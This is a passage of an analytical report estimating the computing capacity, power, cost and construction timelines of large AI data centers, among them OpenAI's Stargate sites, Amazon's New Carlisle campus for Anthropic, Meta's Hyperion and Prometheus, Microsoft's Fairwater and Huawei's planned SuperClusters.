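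Vantage is building four data centers north of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, at a cost of more than $15 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In late July 2026, two were about half roofed and a third had half its foundation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

The evidence from Michigan is older. In March, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* showed visible groundwork for only one of the three planned buildings. The projected date is based on the schedule of the local utility, DTE Energy, which will supply all the power and plans to deliver the full load in December 2027, with a possible extra year. The project has met local opposition. OpenAI and its partners have offered $10 million to improve a recreation center in the nearby city of Saline, and OpenAI has promised Michigan college students up to $45 million in credits for its coding tool, Codex.

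### The SoftBank sites and Abu Dhabi

SoftBank's two sites are furthest behind their original schedule. OpenAI gave them 18 months, which end in March 2027. In Milam County, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy was putting up the frame and roof of the first building in March 2026, and filings indicated that the building would be ready by October. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that the whole site will not be running until the end of 2028.

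OpenAI also wrote that the data center in Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate in 2026. The site is a former General Motors factory that SoftBank and Foxconn are converting to make data center equipment. In June 2026 Baxtel reported that SoftBank now expected to use the factory for equipment, after the city banned new data center proposals. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown*, updated in August, still projects a 214-megawatt data center by March 2027 and shows a building with most of its roof in place. Its power figure comes from subtracting Milam County's 1.2 gigawatts from the 1.5 gigawatts OpenAI announced for the two sites together, so it isn't evidence that SoftBank still plans to put chips in Lordstown.

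The UAE campus is the first Stargate site outside the United States, so if chips are counted by location, its chips belong in neither the US nor the Chinese total. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated they would be ready around December 1, but its newest satellite image is more than a year old.

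Chip supply could limit this site more than construction. Reported export agreements allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these are Blackwell GPUs, they equal about 250,000 H100e, just enough for the first phase. Reaching two million H100e by January 2028 would take a larger allowance or much faster chips.

### How the program is financed

Developers raise money for the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips, and OpenAI commits to use the computing capacity for years, so most of the money does not come directly from OpenAI. Oracle and OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Oracle has signed an 18-year lease in New Mexico.

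The $500 billion headline figure matches 10 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt, the rough cost that industry executives gave Reuters. Epoch AI's estimates for the seven US sites total about $263 billion, or $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

A newer deal shows how much these arrangements depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy will own and operate. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, is providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). If OpenAI cancels and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion.

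The Ohio campus is supposed to have at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, as much as was originally promised for the whole Stargate program. However, only 800 megawatts of computing capacity are due in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. In a comparison that ends in 2028, the campus counts as announced capacity, and at most 8 percent of it is relevant.

### Delays and opposition in 2026

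OpenAI has turned to smaller sites because it could not wait for its large ones. In September 2026, it and Anthropic were looking for facilities of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet demand while the gigawatt projects lagged, according to Uko (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips at several US sites. This scattered capacity helps OpenAI serve its users but adds little to the largest cluster on which it can train a model.

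Local resistance is growing too. Three residents of Effingham County, Georgia, sued OpenAI and county officials on November 6 over Project Camellia, a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus. OpenAI has applied for a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands there. The company discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won races in the November elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*.

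OpenAI responded on November 5 by pledging to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future campuses that it both owns and operates, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* reported. The pledge therefore excludes Abilene and the Ohio campus that SB Energy will own.

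## Amazon's Project Rainier and the New Carlisle site

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, is second only to Colossus 2 in IT power. It is the largest part of Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic and equipped with its own Trainium chips. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and said it might invest up to $20 billion more, according to Anthropic.

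### From seven buildings to eighteen

Workers began clearing the land in February 2024, and seven buildings were running sixteen months later. The table uses dates from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Buildings working | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 | $15.1 billion |
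| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 | $72.9 billion |

The first three stages each made New Carlisle the largest known site by computing capacity, though other sites soon passed it.

Amazon cools these buildings with outside air, so Epoch AI has no large fans to count and dates the buildings mainly by their roofs and backup generators. It assumes a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. Its estimate for the first stage has better support. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That is about 330,000 H100e, within 10 percent of Epoch AI's estimate. Amazon called the project "fully operational"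 that month, although only seven of about 30 planned buildings were operating.

The estimate for the latest stage is the least certain. In a satellite image from June 2026, Buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but workers were still installing the equipment around them. Epoch AI estimated an October start by applying its five-month rule and then adding four months. If the two buildings are not yet running, New Carlisle has 686,000 H100e and ranks fifth in the world instead of third.

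Amazon has been a little slower than outsiders expected. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the campus would pass one gigawatt of facility power in January 2026. Epoch's later estimates put the date in March, using its usual factor of 1.2 to account for Amazon's cooling and electrical losses.

For 2028, Epoch AI took the power of the last 14 buildings from an air quality permit that Amazon filed in May 2026. It based their completion date on the first 16 buildings, which took 22 months from a similar stage. Its log is inconsistent about when the last 14 reached that stage, recording visible foundations in May 2026 but bare land in the same place on June 3. If the June description is right, the campus will probably not be complete until the middle of 2028. Epoch AI's total of 1,925 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.3 gigawatts of facility power, is close to Amazon's plan for the full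 campus, which DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives as 2.2 gigawatts.

### Computing capacity per megawatt

Dividing each site's computing capacity by its IT power shows why New Carlisle ranks above Abilene by power but below it by computing capacity:

- New Carlisle: 818,000 H100e ÷ 1,037 MW = 789 H100e per megawatt
- Abilene: 1,019,000 H100e ÷ 824 MW = 1,237 H100e per megawatt

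Abilene gets 57 percent more computing capacity from each megawatt than New Carlisle because it uses newer chips. Each of its Nvidia GPUs takes about 2,060 watts of IT power, including its share of the servers and network, and counts as 2.5 H100e. A Trainium2 takes about 870 watts, according to Epoch AI's figures, and counts as 0.66 H100e, so it uses 42 percent as much power as the Nvidia chip but provides only 26 percent as much computing capacity.

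The 870 watts is an estimate. For chips that Nvidia doesn't make, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment, a ratio it took from an Nvidia system. Amazon's servers may need more or less than that. Each of Amazon's Trainium2 buildings in the database has about 57 megawatts, so an error in the 870-watt estimate would affect every site.

Ron Diamant, who leads the design of Amazon's Trainium chips, said that Project Rainier needed about a gigawatt for a potential 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per second (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*). If the gigawatt is facility power, this is about 790 H100e per megawatt of IT power. As a rough check, Epoch AI's figures for the first 16 buildings give 754.

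New Carlisle's power lead over Abilene is less certain than its deficit in computing capacity. Crusoe disclosed Abilene's power, but New Carlisle's is an estimate that could be off by the usual factor of 1.4, which gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. At the low end, Abilene would have more power as well as more computing capacity.

New Carlisle's rankings by power and by computing capacity will diverge further by 2028. Epoch AI expects it to have the second-most IT power of any site it tracks, behind Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. But the Stargate campus in New Mexico, with 9 percent less power, should have almost three times as much computing capacity (5.1 million H100e against 1.75 million). Part of this gap comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Amazon will fill the new Indiana buildings with Trainium3. Anthropic's contract also covers the next chip, Trainium4, and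 if Amazon installs that instead, the projected computing capacity for New Carlisle is probably too low.

### Trainium2 and Trainium3

Trainium2 is a fairly small chip that Amazon uses in very large numbers. Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, does almost twice as much arithmetic per second. The table lists the manufacturers' specifications for both chips and for two Nvidia chips. Memory in the table means high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read from it.

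| Chip | 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 (in an NVL72 rack) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 186 | 8.0 | 72 |
| Trainium2 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 | 64 |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 | 1.27 | 144 | 4.9 | up to 144 |

The last column matters most for training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it among many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Amazon joins four servers of 16 Trainium2 chips each into a 64-chip UltraServer, using fast direct links called NeuronLink. A slower network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects UltraServers within and between buildings.

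One Trainium2 UltraServer has about 42 H100e, against roughly 180 in an Nvidia NVL72 rack. A training run on Trainium2 therefore has to send more of its traffic over the slower network between UltraServers, and may lose more of its peak speed. The H100e count doesn't reflect this, so it probably slightly overstates New Carlisle's capacity for training. Trainium3 closes the gap, with about 183 H100e in a full group of 144 chips.

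H100e understates Trainium2's performance in answering users' questions, however. To produce each word, a chip must read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Measured by bandwidth, a Trainium2 is equivalent to 0.87 of an H100 instead of 0.66, and Abilene's advantage per megawatt falls from 57 percent to about 17 percent.

Trainium may also have a cost advantage. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says it offers high performance at a much lower price. Epoch AI's estimates imply the opposite, at about $48,000 per H100e at New Carlisle and $31,000 at Abilene. But these estimates are inconclusive because Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every kind of chip, which makes any site that needs more power for the same computing power look more expensive.

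### What Anthropic trains there

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has named a Claude model trained at New Carlisle or disclosed the size of a training run there. Amazon wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was using Rainier "to build and deploy" Claude, and that the project provided more than five times the computing power behind Anthropic's previous models. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and called AWS its primary training provider.

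According to Albergotti, Anthropic used most of the chips in October 2025 to answer users' questions. It used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when demand rose. A run that uses its chips for 12 hours a night can do at most half the arithmetic they could do around the clock.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still works this way. It projected that in 2026 training would cost more than twice as much as serving users, according to *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026). Some of that training may run on other companies' chips. Anthropic has software that assigns work among Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

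### The Mississippi sites

Amazon has two more Trainium campuses near Jackson, Mississippi, that are probably part of Rainier.

| Site | IT power now (MW) | Capacity now (H100e) | IT power in 2028 (MW) | Capacity in 2028 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 | 1,746,000 |
| Madison, in Canton, Mississippi | 284 | 214,000 | 683 | 514,000 |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | 228 | 171,000 | 840 | 788,000 |
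| Total | 1,549 | 1,203,000 | 3,448 | 3,048,000 |

Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland* both list Anthropic as a "speculative" user. Albergotti's source placed Rainier in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, which supports Anthropic's link to these sites. Anthropic's count of a million chips is not further evidence of the link, because New Carlisle alone held about that many by April.

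Both Mississippi sites are behind their earlier schedules. Epoch AI once expected Madison to reach full size in September 2026 and now expects it in March 2028. Ridgeland's expected completion has moved from September 2027 to September 2028, though the planned site has also grown.

Together the three campuses have more computing capacity than Abilene. But Indiana and Mississippi are about 1,000 kilometers apart, and Amazon has not shown that it can train one model across that distance. New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e is therefore the better guide to the size of a single training run.

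Anthropic also expected Amazon to deliver nearly a gigawatt of new Trainium capacity by the end of 2026. The buildings that Epoch AI dates to the months after that announcement add only 355 megawatts of IT power, or about 430 megawatts of facility power. The rest may be at Amazon sites that Epoch AI hasn't found, or it may be late.

### Anthropic's other contracts

Amazon is one of more than a dozen companies that have agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* totaled the deals Anthropic had signed since October 2025. According to 龙玥's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese summary of that article, they came to at least 14.8 gigawatts, of which Amazon and Google will supply 11.

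The prospectus and its amendments show how much Anthropic has promised to pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The table adds the largest of the other deals.

| Supplier | Hardware | Capacity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | about 6 GW | at least $121.3 billion |
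| Amazon | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs, including those at the Colossus sites | not given | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | about 1 GW | at least $44.9 billion |
| AMD | GPUs | up to 2 GW | not given |

The AMD figure comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The rows can't simply be added together, because some deals are for chips and others for finished data centers, and chips from one deal may go into buildings from another. One example is a 330-megawatt campus in Louisiana, which the developer Hut 8 is building and the cloud company Fluidstack will run, using Google TPUs supplied by Anthropic. Parekh reports that it should start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

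Louisiana is part of Anthropic's wider move away from the big cloud companies, which also compete with it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025). Forlini reported that Anthropic has since committed $125.2 billion in rent over five years for sites where partners provide the buildings and power.

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and about half the total falls after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of this spending will therefore pay for capacity that arrives or remains in use well after 2028. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's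 case that a shortage of money was unlikely to be the first thing to stop AI developers from growing.

Measured AI, cited by Parekh, puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 gigawatts in 2026, and expects 9.5 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If these figures refer to facility power, New Carlisle has about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity now and will have about 15 percent in 2028, even though it will have nearly doubled in size.

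## Meta Hyperion and the other US sites due in 2027 and 2028

Four sites outside the Stargate program could overtake Colossus 2 by the end of 2028: Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Goodnight in Texas. Of these, only Fairwater has chips running. Meta also has a smaller site, Prometheus in Ohio, which is already one of the five largest in the world. The table combines the latest projections from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *QTS Cedar Rapids*, *Goodnight* and *Meta Prometheus*.

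| Site | Chip owner | Late 2026 (H100e) | End of 2027 (H100e) | End of 2028 (H100e) | IT power, end of 2028 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 446,000 | 889,000 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 2,836,000 | 1,117 |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | possibly Meta | 0 | 2,251,000 | 2,251,000 | 1,133 |
| Goodnight, Texas | probably Google | 0 | 2,011,000 | 2,011,000 | 1,006 |
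| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 989,000 | 1,164,000 | 1,022 |

The Fairwater and Goodnight projections date from July 2026 and the others from October or November.

### What Meta has announced at Hyperion

Meta announced the Louisiana campus in December 2024 as a $10 billion data center with 4 million square feet of floor space on the 2,250-acre former Franklin Farm site in Richland Parish (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*). The budget rose to $27 billion in 2025 and to more than $50 billion in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*, 2026). Meta also bought about 1,400 acres next to the site (Goldman, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, 2026).

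The July plan calls for nearly 10 million square feet and 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The 5 gigawatts is about four times the current IT power of Colossus 2. The announcement gave no date for reaching that capacity.

The $50 billion probably doesn't include the chips. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical work, and another $26 billion for servers and networks. At those rates, five gigawatts would cost about $60 billion without the servers and networks, and $190 billion with them.

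The evidence on how Meta is financing the campus is more limited. gentic.news reports that Meta can leave its lease every four years. If so, Blue Owl, the investment firm that also helped to finance Abilene, bears much of the risk that demand for AI falls short. Meta's electricity contract lasts 20 years, though.

### The gas plants

The utility Entergy Louisiana is building gas-fired power plants to supply Hyperion. In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to approve the first three. They will produce 2,262 megawatts and cost $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy is building two at Franklin Farms, beside the campus, and the third at another site nearby.

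In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants (Blum (2026), *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). S&P Global puts their capacity at 5.2 gigawatts, so all ten plants would produce about 7.5 gigawatts. That fits Meta's plan for 5 gigawatts of IT power, which needs roughly 6 to 7 gigawatts of facility power. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group critical of the project, expects the campus to draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans (IEEFA (2026), *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents*).

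The commission hasn't yet approved the seven additional plants. It voted four to one to fast-track them under a December 2025 rule, the "lightning directive", which lets utilities skip going to the market to justify new plants, according to WBRZ. It is due to decide on December 16, but local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). One of the plants already under construction is over its original budget (Hawkins 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*).

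A defeat for Entergy in December would threaten the 5-gigawatt plan but have little effect on Hyperion's 2028 capacity, because Epoch AI's projections rely on the three plants the commission has already approved.

### Hyperion's construction and projected size

Crews began clearing the land in December 2024. In a satellite image from September 19, 2026, three of the nine main buildings looked complete, and their cooling equipment looked nearly complete. Three more had finished or nearly finished roofs, two were at earlier stages, and the last was only an outline on the ground.

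None of Hyperion's buildings is running, although Buildings 1 and 2 had roofs by April. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating five months after it gets its roof, but it estimates a later date if power or cooling is missing. It now bases Hyperion's opening dates on Entergy's schedule for the gas plants.

| Date of Epoch AI's forecast | Capacity (million H100e) | IT power (MW) | When |
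|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 | not given | On completion, date unclear |
| June 2026 | 3.7 | about 1,632 | January 2028 |
| November 27, 2026 | 2.84 | 1,117 | End of 2028 |
| November 27, 2026 | 5.24 | 2,064 | End of 2029 |

The first and last forecasts roughly agree on the size of the completed nine-building campus, at 5 million H100e or slightly more. The June forecast put most of that capacity in January 2028. In the newest forecast, the site has almost a quarter less than that at the end of 2028 and reaches full size a year later.

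The 2028 figure depends more on the power plants than on the buildings. The two Franklin Farms plants will produce 1,508 megawatts. Dividing that by 1.35 to account for cooling and losses gives Epoch AI's figure of 1,117 megawatts of IT power. At the same ratio, the full 2,064 megawatts of IT power would need about 2.8 gigawatts of electricity, half a gigawatt more than the three approved plants can produce. The rest would have to come from elsewhere on Entergy's grid.

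Hyperion could also open earlier. The 2025 approval included a new 500-kilovolt transmission line and a substation, so Entergy may be able to supply some buildings from the grid before the plants are ready.

### Prometheus, Meta's largest running site

Prometheus spans an entire business park in New Albany, Ohio. To build it quickly, Meta combined ordinary data centers, space in other companies' buildings, and rows of weatherproof tents. Epoch AI ranked it fourth in the world by computing capacity in late November 2026, with 770,000 H100e on 676 megawatts of IT power. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta was 1,000 H100e behind.

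Each group of six tents needs its own gas power plant. On August 31 a drone filmed the first plant, Socrates South, and its tents in infrared. Turbines with about 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts of capacity were running, and the roof vents of four of the six tents were warm. Epoch AI counted those four tents as operating, which put the site at 536,000 H100e.

The increase to 770,000 is less certain. It depends on Socrates South and a second plant, Socrates North, both having been fully running by November 30. The evidence for this is planning documents and a September video that showed Socrates North's turbines in place but idle. Without Socrates North, Prometheus would have about 595,000 H100e.

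Epoch AI has also lowered its older estimates for Prometheus. In the June chart, the site had about 760,000 H100e in late May, the last point in the trend of a doubling every seven months. The newer estimate for May is 419,000, because the tents were not yet running. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with 686,000, therefore held the record described at the start that month. The last point in the trend was about a tenth too high, too small an error to change the growth rate much.

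Three buildings owned by the developer Vantage should bring Prometheus to 989,000 H100e by July 2027. A third group of tents would take it to 1.16 million in July 2028.

### Fairwater Wisconsin

Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, has the most planned IT power of any site in Epoch AI's database. Microsoft owns the chips, and OpenAI probably shares them. A dedicated network links Fairwater to the Atlanta site (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*).

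Epoch AI counts the first building as operating from April 16, 2026, the date Microsoft gave on X. It estimates that the building has 446,000 H100e, based on Nvidia's B200 chips. A second building of the same size should open in February 2027.

Nearly all the remaining growth comes in one step in May 2028, when Epoch AI assumes that nine more buildings will be running. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and later redesigned it. By May 2026 crews had regraded the land for the nine-building layout, and Epoch AI got its May 2028 date by adding two years, the average construction time it assumes. Some of the buildings will probably open earlier and others later, so the real increase should be more gradual.

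In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be complete by September 2027, with about 5 million H100e. The newer projection puts completion eight months later and capacity about 10 percent lower. If this is right, Fairwater will be the largest campus from May 2028 until the Stargate campus in New Mexico is complete, which Epoch AI expects at the end of 2028.

### Cedar Rapids and Goodnight

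The record at the end of 2027 could belong to either of two sites that have no chips running today.

QTS, which builds data centers and leases them out, is putting up seven buildings in Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. In October 2026 the first three buildings looked complete from above, and chillers were in place. Epoch AI didn't count them as operating because the many cars and trucks outside suggested crews were still testing equipment. It expects those three to open by the end of December with 510,000 H100e, and the other four in November 2027. QTS had given late 2026 and late 2027 as the dates for the two phases.

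In June, Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100e for this site. It later raised the projection to 3.67 million, then cut it to 2.25 million on October 30. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the cut reduced the projected number of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, from about 325,000 to 197,000 and added 202,000 of the older B300. The first three buildings are opening too early to hold many Rubin chips.

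Goodnight is near the town of Claude in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, is putting up the same type of building there. Epoch AI still marks Google as a speculative owner, but Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* reports that Google has confirmed its role. Epoch AI assumes that the site will use Nvidia chips, so the projection will change if Google installs its own TPUs instead.

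A regulatory filing gave September 12, 2026 as the completion date for the first building. In July, Epoch AI projected that Crusoe would miss that date and finish on December 15, based on how long similar buildings took at Abilene. It expects the second building to be finished in February 2027 and all six, with a total of just over 2 million H100e, in October 2027. But Crusoe may build only three or four of the six, and with four the site would have about 1.1 million H100e.

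Cedar Rapids is projected to be 12 percent larger than Goodnight, a difference well within the margin of error. Both are far below the recent trend. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 4.8 million H100e in November 2027, more than twice the projection for either site. A company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could still open a larger site by then, but among the sites Epoch AI tracks, growth in the largest site's capacity slows sharply in 2027. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if training runs kept growing at their recent pace, the largest would use around 2.5 million H100e by late 2027, more than any single site in these projections would have.

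### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

Most of the sites opening in late 2027 and 2028 will probably use Rubin chips instead of Blackwell ones such as the B200 and B300. In a March 2025 roadmap, Nvidia scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026, a larger version called Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, and the next generation, Feynman, for 2028.

The revised figures for Cedar Rapids show how much difference Rubin makes, because the first three buildings there would hold only B300s and the last four only Rubin chips. Dividing each phase's capacity and IT power by its number of chips gives the following:

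| | B300 (first phase) | Rubin (second phase) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 202,000 | 197,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| IT power per chip | about 2,200 W | about 3,500 W |
| H100e per megawatt | about 1,140 | about 2,540 |

A Rubin chip does 3.5 times as much arithmetic as a B300 and needs about 1.6 times as much power, so it provides about 2.2 times the computing capacity per megawatt. With Rubin chips, Hyperion at the end of 2028 would use 8 percent more power than New Carlisle does now but have 3.5 times its computing capacity.

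Epoch AI's projection for Hyperion is also about 2,540 H100e per megawatt, so Epoch seems to assume Rubin chips in every building through 2029. If Nvidia keeps to its roadmap, Meta could buy faster chips for the last buildings to open, which would make the projection too low. The ratios for the later buildings at Fairwater and Goodnight are slightly lower, at about 2,400 and 2,200 H100e per megawatt.

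These figures depend on Rubin arriving on time and in sufficient numbers. If Meta had to fill Hyperion with B300s, the site would have about 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2028 instead of 2.8 million, with the same buildings and power.

### What could delay these sites

Several of these projects have already slipped. The table compares Epoch AI's latest forecasts with those it made in November 2025 or June 2026.

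| Milestone | Earlier forecast | Latest estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first building | March 2026 | April 2026 (running) | 1 month later |
| Goodnight, first building | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months later |
| Prometheus, 1 GW of facility power | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months later |
| Fairwater, complete | September 2027 | May 2028 | 8 months later |
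| Hyperion, first large phase | January 2028 | End of 2028 | 11 months later |
| Cedar Rapids, complete | November 2027 | November 2027 | On time, but 36 percent smaller |

The range for Prometheus depends on how much power its cooling uses. All these changes came within about a year, and some of the projects still have two years to go. If Fairwater is delayed by another eight months, its last nine buildings will not open until January 2029, and its capacity at the end of 2028 could be far below 4.5 million H100e.

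The clearest cause of delay is electricity. Meta has finished or nearly finished buildings at both Hyperion and Prometheus that can't yet run. The last group of tents at Prometheus, in Ohio, looked complete in August 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to operate until their 250-megawatt power plant opens in mid-2028. SpaceXAI avoided such a wait in Memphis by bringing in mobile turbines, and has faced a lawsuit over them since. Large transformers, which convert high-voltage power from the grid for use on a campus, could cause similar delays, but Epoch AI reports no such problem at these five sites.

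Grid connections are also uncertain. A QTS shell company has requested 616 megawatts at Cedar Rapids, which is about what the first phase needs but less than half of what the whole campus would need. In Wisconsin, the regional grid operator planned for 1,480 megawatts of demand from Microsoft at Mount Pleasant in 2026. That is ample for the first two buildings but about half of what all eleven would draw. Goodnight depends less on the grid because, according to Cleanview, two of its six buildings will run entirely on their own gas turbines.

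Local opposition, such as Lordstown's ban on new proposals, is more likely to stop new sites than these five, where construction is well under way. The Louisiana vote does concern power for an existing site, but it mainly affects construction after 2028.

A shortage of money seems a smaller threat through 2028. Epoch AI estimated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or bring in partners to keep building at this rate. Companies this large can probably do so for two more years, though a fall in investors' confidence would affect the later phases first.

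A shortage of chips or memory would reduce capacity even at sites that open on time. The projections for Fairwater, Hyperion, Cedar Rapids and Goodnight together imply about 1.1 million Rubin chips by the end of 2028. Each chip needs stacks of HBM4, a new type of high-bandwidth memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply in quantity. Meta, Microsoft and Google are among Nvidia's largest customers, so they should be among the first to receive Rubin chips. If deliveries are late, they would probably leave some racks empty or install Blackwell chips, which would provide less than half the computing capacity for the same power.

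## Huawei's announced SuperClusters and the supply of Chinese chips

US export rules restrict what Nvidia can sell to China and ban exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately, so Chinese companies increasingly depend on domestic chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line. In September 2025, Huawei announced two clusters that it said would surpass the largest American ones. Whether it can build them depends mostly on how much HBM it can get.

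### The two SuperClusters

Huawei sells Ascend chips in systems called SuperPoDs, which each connect thousands of chips on one fast network. A SuperCluster connects many SuperPoDs over a network based on Ethernet, the standard data center networking technology. Xu announced two generations of each. An EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| System | Chips | 8-bit speed (EFLOPS) | Capacity (H100e) | Date announced in 2025 |
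|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8 | about 4,100 | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | 524,288 | 524 | about 265,000 | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 30 | about 15,000 | Late 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | over 1 million | 2,000 | about 1 million | Late 2027 |

Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have 2.5 times as many processors as xAI's Colossus and 1.3 times its computing power. Both ratios are consistent with the 200,000 H100s that Colossus 1 had in early 2025. But the first phase of Colossus 2, with 278,000 H100e, opened a month after the speech and a year before Huawei's system was due. Colossus 2 now has more than five times the SuperCluster's planned capacity.

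Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) estimated that the SuperCluster would also need more than 10,240 cabinets on about 64,000 square meters, or nine soccer fields, excluding power and cooling equipment. It compared the system with one Oracle introduced in 2024, which has 131,072 Nvidia B200 GPUs. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, Oracle's system has roughly 330,000 H100e, about 25% more than Huawei's, with a quarter as many chips.

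### The Ascend chips through 2028

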